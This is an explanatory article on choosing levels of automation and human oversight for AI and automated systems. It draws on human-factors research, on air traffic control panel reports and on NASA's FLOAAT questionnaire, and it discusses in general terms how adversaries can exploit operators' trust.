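# Deciding how far to automate a function with AI: levels of automation, human oversight and adversaries who undermine trust

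## What is decided when a function is automated

In automation, "a machine agent (usually a computer)" executes a function that a person previously carried out. *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework* (Ruscio, Metge and colleagues, 2024) repeats this definition, which comes from the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley and is the one researchers usually quote. A function here means one separable piece of work inside a larger process, such as noticing that two aircraft are on course to collide. The definition covers both an autopilot that follows fixed rules and an AI model that has learned to read X-rays. Much of the evidence on how people supervise such machines comes from human factors, the study of people at work with technical systems, and a good deal of it predates modern AI.

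For a long time engineers treated automation as a matter of assigning each function to either people or machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed what each does better. People came out ahead in judgment and inductive reasoning, and machines in speed, steady force and deduction. A designer could use the list to give each function to whichever did it better. In *Automation as alien*, Sheridan (2014) considers the list well out of date, because sensors and computers have overtaken people on many of the entries. A deeper problem is that this approach assigns each function entirely to people or to machines, while most real systems divide it between them.

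### Levels: how much the machine does

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels of automation. Their report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), reviewed how an operator on the surface should share control of an undersea vehicle's arms and sensors with a computer. Sheridan later explained in his textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that they proposed the scale because people at the time commonly thought a system was either automated or not.

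The scale has several wordings. The table uses the one that Sheridan printed in 2014, which has nine steps, and adds the second-to-last step from the common ten-level version.

| Level | Sheridan's wording | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Computer offers no assistance: human must do it all" | Everything |
| 2 | "Computer suggests many alternative ways to do the task" | Weighs the options, picks one, acts |
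| 3 | "Computer prioritizes alternative ways to do the task" | Picks from a ranked list, acts |
| 4 | "Computer recommends one way to do the task" | Takes or leaves the advice, acts |
| 5 | "Computer executes that recommendation when and if the human approves" | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | "Computer allows a restricted time for human veto prior to automatic execution" | Can stop the action before time runs out |
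| 7 | "Computer chooses a method, executes and necessarily informs the human" | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | "Computer chooses a method, executes and informs the human only if requested" | Learns of it by asking |
| 9 | (Not in the 2014 version) Computer acts, and its own program settles whether the human hears of it | Learns of it sometimes |
| 10 | "Computer chooses a method, executes and ignores the human" | Nothing |

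The steps between levels are not equally large. If a distracted or overloaded operator does not respond, a level 5 system does nothing, whereas a level 6 system acts. Both designs have "a human who can say no", so a purchaser who reads only that phrase will not know which one is on offer. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) interprets the scale as describing who has final authority. On that interpretation, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most.

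### Stages: which part of the task

One number is still too coarse. Suppose a program picks the best response to an emergency with no human input, but a technician has to carry it out by hand. The choosing belongs near the top of the scale and the doing near the bottom, so the system as a whole has no clear level. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by splitting a task into four stages, each with its own level, and added a procedure for choosing those levels. The stages are:

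- gathering information (the sensors, and what reaches the screen);
- analysing it (combining, comparing, predicting);
- choosing an action;
- carrying the action out.

Ruscio and colleagues, who work at Airbus, illustrate this with an arrival manager, a program that puts the aircraft approaching an airport into a landing order. It uses flight plans, radar tracks and weather to predict each aircraft's path, then works out, for example, that one should lose two minutes to fit its place in the queue. On their scale from 0 (no support) to 5 (fully automated), gathering information is at 3 and analysis is at 5. Choosing an action is only at 2, because the program preselects some advice but the air traffic controller must approve it. Carrying out the action is at 0, because the controller gives the pilots their instructions. If traffic grows, the airport could leave the first two stages unchanged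 and raise the other two by letting preselected instructions take effect unless the controller vetoes them, and by having the system send arrival times directly to the aircraft.

Someone has to choose the function, then the stages within it, then a level of automation for each stage, so "should we automate arrivals?" has no yes-or-no answer.

The level of automation can also change during operation. In adaptive automation, the system changes the level according to altitude, traffic density or another measured quantity. In adaptable automation, the operator changes it. American fighter aircraft carry an adaptive system that takes over the controls when it detects that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a National Academies expert committee, reports that this system has saved several lives, though it may also breed complacency. The comparisons in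 that review favour adaptable designs for most work, because operators who set the level themselves can prepare for the change. However, the research base is thin, and an operator in difficulty may be too busy to change the level.

Critics cited by the National Academies object that scales of automation levels lack a scientific basis, fix the division of labour, and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Defenders answer that levels can vary over time, and that designers must decide who does what anyway, so they should do it explicitly. The objection about interchangeability is the serious one, but it fits Fitts's list better than the 2000 model, because Parasuraman and colleagues start from the observation that automation changes what people do rather than simply reducing their work. Another complaint is that the original scale gives designers no guidance. Sheridan concedes this in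 his textbook, explaining that the 1978 report was never meant to give any, and the scale describes the options without ranking them.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers often describe the person's role with just three terms. A human is *in the loop* if nothing happens until that person approves or acts, as at levels 1 to 5. A human is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself unless the person stops it. Level 6 clearly fits this definition, and level 7 does too if the action is slow enough to interrupt. A human is *out of the loop* if the system acts and nobody can intervene in the individual decision.

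Human-factors researchers also use "out of the loop" to describe an operator who has lost track of what the system is doing, even if the operator must still approve its actions. This double meaning causes confusion. Whether people can do what their formal role allows depends on their time, information, competence and authority.

Time is the easiest to underestimate. Sheridan describes a proposal to let software watch for possible collisions and call the air traffic controller only when one is imminent. The controller must then drop another task, look at the screen, understand the situation, decide, and get a message to the aircraft. Sheridan asks whether there will be enough time, and adds that people sometimes need much longer to recover control than designers expect. If someone needs thirty seconds to understand the question, a ten-second veto window is too short.

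For information, Sheridan's example is the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013. The aircraft was too high on its approach, and the flying pilot picked an autopilot mode that, given the altitude set in the system, made the aircraft start to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. This put the autothrottle, the device that regulates engine power, into a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed. Three people were in the cockpit and none of them noticed the change. The aircraft sank and slowed, an attempt to abort the landing at 100 feet came too late, and it struck the seawall. The crew had every authority to add power. They did not know that they needed to. (The accident report also blamed workload and fatigue, so missing information is not the whole story.)

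Automating a function erodes the operator's competence at it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers commonly leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions, which the machine cannot handle. The operator must monitor the machine and call for help or take over when something goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and diagnostic skill to find the fault, and a person who has spent a year watching a machine do the work has practiced neither.

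An operator has authority if they can overrule the system in practice, with a control that works and without being punished for using it. Sheridan thinks developers need an explicit policy on who has authority and who is accountable for the outcome, because the cause of an accident is often unclear. It may involve unusual weather, software that wasn't designed for that exact case, or a small misunderstanding about what the automation was doing.

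These four matter differently in each arrangement. Time is less pressing for a person in the loop if the process can wait, but without information and competence, each approval becomes a formality. A person on the loop needs all four at once, on short notice, after long stretches in which nothing happened. When the human is out of the loop, the same requirements apply to the people who must test the system and set its limits beforehand, and to those who must review its record and be able to shut it down.

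The National Academies cite the engineer Mica Endsley's "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation makes its overseers less likely to notice trouble and take over in time. A related finding is that more automation improves results when it works but makes them worse when it fails. This is called the "lumberjack effect" because a taller tree falls harder. Sheridan interprets much of the research as implying that some level between full automation and full manual control is best. The National Academies agree that people understand the situation better at intermediate levels than under full automation, but find the gain generally too small to solve the problem.

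Having people and computers work together does not guarantee a better result either. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports an experiment with a simulated control task in which people and a computer generating options together did worse than either generating options alone.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an operator's belief that a system will perform well. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the operator does, and they measure it by counting how often the operator follows the system's output. In *Trust in Automation: Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See argued that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An overloaded controller may follow advice she distrusts because she has no time to work out her own solution. A radiologist may trust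 a program and still check each image because the hospital requires it. Finding out whether oversight works therefore requires looking at reliance, since operators' questionnaire answers may change while their behaviour stays the same.

Over-reliance is following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it or switching it off when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley called these "misuse" and "disuse" in *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse* (1997). Correcting one tends to cause the other, so the aim is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. For example, an arrival manager may be excellent on an ordinary day and poor in a thunderstorm. An operator whose trust matches its average reliability over the year will trust it too little on the ordinary day and too much in the storm.

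Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself, is one way people come to over-rely on a system. It can lead a person to follow a wrong prompt, or to miss a problem because no prompt appeared. Accepting suggestions unchecked may be sensible, rather than biased, when the system is nearly always right and checking is slow. It becomes a problem when people do it out of habit even where evidence against the suggestion is visible.

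The choice of which stage to automate has some influence on how engaged the person stays. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, observe that many AI decision aids produce a finished recommendation with an explanation. The person then starts from the machine's answer and reasons backward to check it. Designers who meant to support the decision have in effect automated the analysis and made the person a passive supervisor. One remedy is to make users commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's. Another is to have the AI present evidence for and against several hypotheses without recommending any. The paper is short and conceptual, with no experiment, so it explains how disengagement could arise but not how large the effect is.

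### What an adversary wants from the operator

The errors described so far are accidental. An adversary, someone who deliberately manipulates a system's inputs or outputs to cause harm or gain an advantage, can exploit both failures of reliance.

One aim of an adversary is to get the operator to accept a wrong output. The adversary might feed the system false signals that it processes as real (spoofing) and count on the operator to accept whatever appears on the screen. Well-founded trust helps the attacker here, because the operator has learned from months of good performance that the system is reliable, and the attack makes it less reliable without changing how it looks.

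The opposite aim is to make operators reject correct outputs. A burglar might set off an alarm every night for a week, then break in on the eighth night, when the alarm still works but the guard no longer gets up. An adversary can similarly cause an AI system to give a run of false warnings or make a few conspicuous mistakes, after which the operators ignore it or turn it off.

An adversary may want staff to trust false outputs or to distrust true ones, and defences against one aim can serve the other. For example, warning staff that the system may be under attack makes them less likely to accept a false output but more likely to reject a true one.

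### A worked example with 1,000 decisions

In this invented example, an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, each either right or wrong, and all errors are equally serious. An operator reviews each decision and can override it, which corrects a wrong decision but makes a right one wrong.

Without an operator, the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs. The operator catches 60% of them, correcting 30 and missing 20, but also wrongly overrides 4% of the 950 correct outputs, which adds 38 errors. The total is 58 errors, eight more than with no operator. The check does harm even though the operator catches most of the AI's mistakes, because there are nineteen times as many correct outputs to spoil as wrong ones to fix.

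Now an adversary raises the AI's errors to 150. The operator, working as before, misses 60 of them and spoils 34 of the 850 right outputs, which leaves 94 errors instead of the 150 there would be without the operator.

Then the attack ends and the AI goes back to making 50 errors. The operator now distrusts the AI because they saw it fail, so they catch 80% of its errors but also override 20% of its correct outputs.

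| Situation | Errors of the AI alone | Errors the operator misses | Right outputs the operator spoils | Errors in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 50 | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| During the attack, same operator | 150 | 60 | 34 | 94 |
| After the attack, distrustful operator | 50 | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Whether a human check helps depends on how often the AI errs as well as on how good the human is. With the original operator, the check prevents more harm than it causes only if the AI's error rate is above 6.25%. This threshold assumes that a missed AI error and a wrong override do equal harm. If a missed error did twice as much harm as a wrong override, the AI alone would cause 100 units of harm before the attack and the AI with the operator 78, so the check would be worth having even under ordinary conditions.

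The last row has the most errors, even though it describes a period with no attack. Compared with the calm period's 58 errors per thousand decisions, the attack added 36 and the distrust afterwards added 142. More suspicion would not have helped during the attack either. An operator who misses 20% of the AI's errors and spoils 20% of its correct outputs ends up with 200 errors per thousand however good or bad the AI is, which is more than the 150 the AI made at its worst.

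How long such distrust lasts depends partly on what the operator sees. Each error the operator catches confirms the suspicion, but a wrong override often goes unnoticed because the operator sees only its result, not what the AI's choice would have led to. Unless someone later compares the two, the operator can spoil 190 good decisions in every thousand and have no reason to stop.

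## Air traffic control: choosing a level for each stage of a task

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. When two aircraft are on course to come closer together than the rules permit, which controllers call a conflict, somebody has to notice it, find a solution and tell at least one of the pilots. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) was the first of two reports on how far computers should take over such work in the United States. Its expert panel found the work still largely manual, with a few aids such as automated conflict warnings. Traffic was growing, and the panel ruled out simply hiring more controllers and giving each a smaller area of airspace. It also declined to name one correct level of automation, noting that most people would want an alarm clock at level 7 or higher on the ten-level scale and a baby-sitting robot at level 2 or lower.

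Parasuraman and colleagues published their selection procedure three years later, as "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far. The designer identifies which of the four stages a function involves, proposes a level for each, and assesses how the proposal would affect the person who works with it. These effects are the primary criteria. Parasuraman lists four in *Designing automation for human use* (2000): mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is about to happen), complacency and loss of skill. If the proposal meets these criteria, the designer applies the secondary ones, chiefly how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong outcome would do. If the proposal fails, the designer changes it and evaluates it again.

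Here, whether the machine is good enough is the second question, though an engineer would probably ask it first. An accurate machine can therefore still fail because of its effect on its operator.

Resolving conflicts between aircraft involves all four stages. Suppose a designer starts with an ambitious system in which a computer gathers the aircraft positions, predicts conflicts, chooses how to resolve each one and transmits the instruction to the aircraft unless the controller vetoes it within twenty seconds.

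### Finding the conflict

The proposal is fairly sound for the first two stages. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), the second report by the National Research Council's panel, lists noticing rare, unexpected events and projecting complicated flight paths through space and time among the tasks controllers do badly. A computer does both without getting tired. Automating them lowers the controller's workload, and a good display of predicted conflicts should improve her understanding of the traffic.

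How much it improves depends on details that a single "level" hides. The panel divided the automation of information into six features:

- filtering out what is irrelevant;
- sending each user what concerns them;
- turning raw data into something useful, such as the time until two aircraft meet;
- stating how certain the data are;
- checking one sensor against another;
- answering users' requests.

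For filtering alone, the computer can either grey out the aircraft it considers irrelevant or remove them from the screen. An alert controller may still spot a conflict that the computer missed if the aircraft are greyed out, but she can't if they have been removed.

Complacency and skill loss count against the proposal even at these early stages. A controller who is used to a good list of conflicts will look for others less often and get worse at finding them. The panel still recommended high automation for gathering, combining and presenting information, provided that it is reliable. A person can still catch an error made at these stages before any aircraft changes course.

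### Resolving it

The other half of the proposal does badly. It usefully reduces the controller's workload, but she no longer works out the solutions herself, so she knows less about why each aircraft is where it is. She is also likely to grow complacent and get out of practice. The panel worried about teamwork too, since controllers and pilots settle many conflicts by talking to each other.

The right level also depends on how much harm a wrong outcome would do. The National Research Council panel contrasted handing an aircraft over to the next controller, which has predictable consequences and little risk, with giving an aircraft an instruction, which is less certain because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. This uncertainty is about what other people will do after the decision, so better prediction software does not remove it. The panel therefore recommended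 high automation of decisions only where uncertainty and risk are low. Where they are high, it recommended that the computer do no more than suggest one preferred option (level 4).

So the designer lowers the third stage from level 6 to level 4 and tries again. The designer must then decide whether, at the fourth stage, the controller should send the computer's suggested turn to the aircraft with one keystroke or say it over the radio. The keystroke is quicker, but the National Research Council panel preferred the voice, particularly when the computer has narrowed the choice to one option, because having to speak the instruction encourages the controller to review it. That is plausible, though a controller can presumably read out an instruction without noticing that it is wrong. The panel similarly wanted pilots to have to make an active choice to load an incoming instruction into the flight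 computer.

| Stage | First proposal | After the criteria | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High | High | People watch poorly for rare events |
| Analysing it | High | High | People project complicated flight paths poorly |
| Choosing an action | Level 6 (veto) | Level 4 (one suggestion) | Uncertain outcome, high cost, fading skill and awareness |
| Carrying it out | Automatic | By voice | Speaking prompts a review |

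The panel allowed risky tasks to exceed the level 4 limit if the design prevents loss of vigilance, awareness, skill and teamwork, and lets people recover from a failure. These conditions are demanding, but a vendor could easily claim to have met them. For highly automated systems, the panel also suggested adaptable automation.

The procedure's results closely match the panel's, but this only weakly confirms either, because Wickens and Parasuraman were among the editors of the 1998 report. Calling the procedure "objective" is also an overstatement. In this example, workload is a reason to automate more, while skill and awareness are reasons to automate less, and the criteria have no weights. Parasuraman calls the approach qualitative. Two designers could agree about every effect and still choose different levels, a problem NASA later tried to solve with numerical scores.

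### Time to recover

The National Research Council panel expected the automation, or something it depends on, to fail sooner or later. Safety then depends on how far the time available exceeds the time people need to recover. Two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so a gap of 80 nautical miles leaves five minutes. If the conflict software fails at that point and the controller needs two minutes to rebuild her picture of the traffic and one more to get a turn under way, the margin is two minutes. If she needs six minutes, she is a minute short. The panel warned policy makers that a safety model based on the median response time can have very different implications from one based on the longest.

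Automation can reduce controllers' margin for recovering from a failure, because their skills fade while the system's extra capacity, often the reason for buying it, allows more aircraft into the airspace. The panel recommended that recovery should never depend on skills that are likely to fade, but at some traffic density even the best-trained controller may be unable to take over.

Homola, in *Analysis of Human and Automated Separation Assurance at Varying Traffic Levels*, compared conflict resolution by controllers working manually, by controllers using a resolution algorithm, and by the algorithm alone, at the traffic level of the day and at two and three times that level. The results suggested that automation brought significant safety benefits. This is probably the best argument against treating level 4 as a permanent limit. If controllers cannot resolve conflicts safely in triple traffic,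 leaving the decision to them is no longer the cautious choice, and they should not be listed as the backup either.

### Eighteen experiments

The procedure works only if designers can predict how a given level will affect people. The main evidence that they can is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues, which pooled 18 earlier experiments that each compared at least two "degrees" of automation. A system has a higher degree if it automates a later stage, or automates the same stage to a higher level. For each of six measures, the team calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (the measure falls consistently as automation rises) through 0 (no consistent relation) to +1 (it rises consistently).

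| Measure | Experiments | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task, after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Second task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 |
| Second task, after a breakdown | 3 | 0 |
| Workload as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures show the lumberjack effect. The team found no degree of automation low enough to bring the gains without the drawbacks, which counts against the popular advice to choose a medium level. The evidence is strongest for the two main-task results. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold of statistical significance. Of the experiments on situation awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect, and two found that it rose.

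The most important result for air traffic control comes from six experiments that compared automation that only analysed the situation with automation that also helped to choose the action. In these experiments, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The team argues that people who choose actions themselves have to keep understanding the situation, so they cope better when the machine stops. The 1998 panel drew its line at almost the same point, between analysing the situation and helping to choose the action.

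The evidence for this line is weaker than a correlation of −0.90 suggests. Judging by the individual results, only two of the six experiments measured what happened after a breakdown, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had helped to run both. The method also recorded only whether a difference was statistically significant, not how big it was. The correlation therefore means that performance got worse very consistently, but it doesn't show by how much, which a designer needs to know to weigh a routine gain against a rare disaster.

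### Do professionals show the same effect?

Most of the people in these experiments were students. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) identifies four experiments that used other participants. Two recruited military personnel, and with more automation their routine performance got worse in one experiment and did not change in the other. Airline pilots in a full simulator did better with more automation, but that experiment contributed no measure of performance after a breakdown. Only the fourth experiment used working air traffic controllers, and it found no effect on any of the six measures.

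Four experiments are too few to show that professionals are immune, or to support the prediction about professionals that a control room designer would use them to make.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning then reported a test of their own in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). In a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room, licensed crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. They worked either without automation or with a computerised system at one of three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. The expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the 2014 findings to complex work.

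The authors of the meta-analysis objected. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), made five complaints:

- The wrong thing failed. A valve in the plant did not close, while the computerised procedures went on working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support itself breaks down or gives bad advice.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators which readings were important. Knowing that a valve's position matters is different from knowing whether the valve is open.
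- The operators' own ratings did show them feeling more out of the loop with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.
- It did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare routine work with failure.

The first complaint is the strongest. An aid that keeps working while the plant fails ought to help, so finding that it does no harm does not test the trade-off. The complaint about size is also fair, but the meta-analysis has a similar weakness, since it counted every non-significant difference as a tie. The results still support a narrower finding, that in a realistic control room, more automated procedures did not make trained crews measurably worse at handling a fault in the plant. Wickens and colleagues concede that whether the lumberjack effect applies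 to complex real work is still an open question. Since Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification of automation failures in 2024, the debate has shifted to what counts as such a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning would consider dropping levels of automation altogether. They cite a working group of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had written policies around a fixed ladder of automation levels and then abandoned them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, and the combinations can't be ranked from less to more automated. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a workshop on automated drilling where a speaker asked whether anybody found the levels useful and nobody said yes. Giving each stage its own level addresses part of the airlines' complaint. But Jamieson and Skraaning argue that adding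 more scales leads to describing each particular case, without making general predictions that a designer could use.

They may well be right about the predictions. But the procedure is also useful as a list of questions that a purchaser would otherwise forget to ask, even if the correlations don't hold.

*Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, another air traffic control study, favours the panel's line for a different reason. It tested a system that intervened according to the quality of the controller's decisions. More of this support left participants more frustrated and less willing to accept it, and their workload ratings did not improve. The researchers suggest helping people to combine information instead, and leaving the decision entirely to them. Controllers are likely to switch off a tool they resent, even if it improves performance in a breakdown.

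None of this evidence comes from current AI systems. The 1998 panel judged learning systems too immature for operational use, and the 18 experiments all predate 2014. The criteria can still be applied to an AI tool that proposes conflict resolutions, but the correlations don't directly show how controllers would cope with a tool that gives a fluent explanation for a bad turn.

### Faults that adapt to the defender

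Reliability is a secondary criterion in the procedure, and analysts usually estimate it by counting or calculating failures. The National Research Council panel described one method, the fault tree. An analyst starts with a serious failure, such as the loss of radar, and works backwards to the faults that could produce it. Radar is lost if the antennas, the displays or the computers fail, and the computers fail only if the main one and its backup are both down. If each computer is down for one hour in a thousand, and the two fail independently, both are down at the same time for one hour in a million.

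The panel advised extreme caution with such numbers. Estimates of very rare events are uncertain, and it is hard to give a failure rate for either software or people. There are also events no analyst would think of, such as when a construction worker cut the power to New York's approach control centre with a digger.

All of these are accidents, but an adversary could time failures for when controllers are least likely to catch them. Suppose conflict software misses ten conflicts a year (the figures are invented). Controllers catch 95% of the missed conflicts in ordinary hours, but only half of them in the busiest hour of the day. If one of the ten misses falls in the busiest hour and nine fall elsewhere, controllers will fail to catch an expected 9 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.5, or about one a year. If an adversary causes all ten misses in the busiest hour, the expected number rises to five. The software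 has the same failure rate in both cases, so a designer who looks only at that rate will choose the same level of automation for both.

Engineers also can't assume that the two computers will fail independently under attack. If both run the same software, an attacker who finds one flaw can bring them down together, and the one-in-a-million figure no longer holds. Unlike a worn-out part, an attacker also learns, and will look for a way round any check that engineers add.

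In a passage on surveillance equipment, the National Research Council panel called the jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation "major concerns". But its recommendations on levels of automation do not address such deliberate interference. When it listed why automation might fail, it named software bugs, poor design and aging hardware.

This omission affects the part of the advice that looked safest. The panel recommended the most automation for gathering and analysing information because a person would still make the risky decision. But false position signals enter at the gathering stage. The computer then predicts conflicts from them and suggests a solution that would be sensible if the signals were true. A controller at level 4 can refuse the suggestion, but everything on her screen supports it.

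One of the panel's six features, checking one sensor against another, is a partial defence. Radar measures an aircraft's position from the ground, so it can expose a false position that the aircraft broadcasts. Yet the panel also expected broadcast positions, which usually come from satellite navigation, to eventually replace secondary radar, which is slower and more expensive. The change would also improve accuracy, but it would remove an independent measurement that an attacker would otherwise have to fake.

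## Spacecraft: scoring each function with NASA's questionnaire

The air traffic procedure listed effects for a designer to consider but did not assign them weights. A team at NASA's Johnson Space Center tried to make the same kind of judgment by calculation. *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy* (Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, 2003) describes a questionnaire and a spreadsheet that converts the answers into a recommended level for each function. NASA later called the method the Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool (FLOAAT).

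The team was designing flight management software for the Orbital Space Plane, a crewed vehicle NASA was then planning. The software would monitor the flight and replan it when something went wrong. On Apollo and the Space Shuttle, flight controllers on the ground had made most of these decisions, largely because onboard computers were at first too weak and later because changing the arrangement would have cost too much. The new vehicle could not rely so heavily on ground controllers, because some decisions that keep a crew alive must be made in a split second and because NASA also wanted to be able to launch it empty as a rescue craft.

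The team searched the literature up to 2002 for advice on how autonomous such software should be. It found tests of how clever a finished machine was, such as obstacle courses and strategy games, but no standard method for choosing a level of autonomy during design. The literature generally assumed that complete autonomy should be the goal for every system. The team started instead from the view that each function needs its own level, often an intermediate one.

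### Eight levels for each step

The team sorted functions into four steps that closely match the four stages of a task, but took their names from the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act). John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised the loop to describe how fighter pilots make decisions. To orient is to analyse the situation. Each step has its own scale, shortened here:

| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
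|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Computer gathers and filters data, shows none | Computer interprets data, shows no result | Computer ranks options, shows no result | Computer acts, allows no intervention |
| 7 | Shows only that the program is running | Shows results only in programmed contexts | Shows a shortened ranking without reasons | Acts, informs people only if the context requires it, allows an override afterwards |
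| 6 | Shows filtered data by priority | Interprets data, shows all results | Shows a shortened ranking with reasons | Acts, informs people, allows an override afterwards |
| 5 | Shows filtered data without priorities | Interprets data, with a person as backup | Shows the full ranking with reasons | Allows a veto for a time that depends on the situation |
| 4 | Shows all data, highlights what is relevant | Analyses and predicts, but a person interprets | Both rank, and the computer's ranking takes precedence | Allows a veto for a preset time |
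| 3 | Shows all data, but a person does the monitoring | As 4, with a person backing up the analysis | Both rank, and the person's ranking takes precedence | Acts after a person approves |
| 2 | Person monitors, computer is backup | Person analyses, computer is backup | Person ranks, with the computer as a tool | Person acts, computer is backup |
| 1 | Person only | Person only | Person only | Person only |

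Human approval is level 5 on Sheridan's scale but level 3 on NASA's, so a contract that specifies "level 5" without naming the scale could mean either that a person must approve or that a person may only veto.

Much of the scale concerns what people can see. From level 5 to level 8 in the "decide" column, the computer does all the ranking, and the only change is that it shows people less of it. At the top level, a person may still have a veto at the next step but has nothing to base it on.

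### From answers to a level

For a "decide" function, the questionnaire has 35 questions, most with five possible answers from high to low. The first half produces a trust limit, which is the highest level of automation at which people would trust the function. The second half produces a cost/benefit limit, the level with the best ratio of costs to benefits. The first version produced a single number, but Proud and colleagues split it because a cheap and capable function is no use if the crew doesn't trust it, and automating a function they do trust may still cost too much.

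Some trust questions cover whether designers can foresee every situation and how far anyone has automated the function before. Others cover whether a person can understand how the function works, recognise when to override it, and come up with a better answer. In the notes, if-then rules rate high on understandability and neural networks rate low, so most current AI would score poorly on that question.

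Another question is how much of the function is "art" rather than "science". In the team's example, an engine will shut down in 20 seconds and the computer picks Morón in Spain as the emergency landing site. A flight controller knows that the faulty engine will keep pushing for those 20 seconds and that the secondary engines will then add thrust, so the vehicle can reach Zaragoza, a better site. The computer reaches the same conclusion 20 seconds later. A function that needs this kind of interpretation is hard to automate.

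The cost/benefit questions cover the time available, the importance of the function to crew safety, the amount of code and testing, and how much mental work or boredom automation would spare people. The same fact can raise one limit and lower the other. For example, a rapid climb to orbit lowers the trust limit because there is no time to ask the ground for help if something unexpected happens, but it raises the cost/benefit limit because there is no time for people to do the work themselves.

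The spreadsheet weights the answers and converts them to the scale for that step. A "high" answer favours autonomy on some questions and counts against it on others, which makes it harder for respondents to steer the result. The paper doesn't give the weights, but an invented example shows how much they can matter. Suppose three trust questions are scored from 1 to 5, with 5 favouring autonomy, and the spreadsheet converts their average linearly, so that 1 becomes level 1 and 5 becomes level 8. The function is easy to understand (5), has a short track record (2) and copes poorly with surprises (2).

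| Weights | Average answer | Level |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Understanding counts three times | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Track record counts three times | 2.6 | 3.8 |

For an "act" function, the last two rows differ roughly in whether a human can override the action afterwards or veto it beforehand. The experts gave the same answers each time, so whoever set the weights chose the level of automation.

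The designer takes the lower of the spreadsheet's two limits. If that is the trust limit, the team can accept it or try to raise trust through test projects and user education. If it is the cost/benefit limit, the team can accept it or look for cheaper or more useful automation.

### An abort on the launch pad

In a pad abort, the crew escapes from a launch vehicle that is still on the ground. The team divided the task into four functions and scored each:

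| Function | Step | Trust limit | Cost/benefit limit | Recommended level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Observe | 4.00 | 7.38 | 4.00 |
| Evaluate | Orient | 5.74 | 6.25 | 5.74 |
| Decide | Decide | 5.84 | 6.50 | 5.84 |
| Execute | Act | 6.76 | 6.63 | 6.63 |

Trust limits the level of automation for the first three functions, and cost/benefit limits it for the fourth. With the scores rounded to the nearest level, the computer would show all the data and highlight what matters (level 4), interpret the data and show every result (level 6), give a short ranking of the options with reasons (level 6), and then start the abort itself (level 7).

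These levels work badly together. The "decide" function lists reasons for a person to read, but the "act" function doesn't wait for anyone to read them. At level 7 a person can still override the action afterwards, but this is of little use once the crew has left the pad, so the human who is formally on the loop can't stop the abort in practice. Scoring each function separately doesn't reveal this problem, so someone still has to check how the levels work together.

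The largest gap is in monitoring, where more automation would be useful but trust seems to prevent it. However, of the 30 "observe" functions in the team's list of 137, 29 have a trust limit of exactly 4.00 and the other has 3.78. Among the "orient" functions, 13 have a limit of exactly 6.00 and none has a higher one. The experts' answers are unlikely to have produced such uniform limits, so the spreadsheet probably imposes a ceiling. The ceiling may come from the question about whether people need an override, since a "yes" restricts the score to levels that allow one. The 4.00 is therefore probably weak evidence about pad monitoring in particular.

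This also affects what the list seems to show about trust. Trust is the lower limit for 85 functions and cost/benefit for 50, with two ties, but without the "observe" functions the count is 55 to 50. The flight phase makes a clearer difference. During ascent, trust is the lower limit for 21 of 23 functions, because automation is valuable when people have no time to act. In orbit, people usually have time to act, and cost/benefit is the lower limit for 23 of 33 functions.

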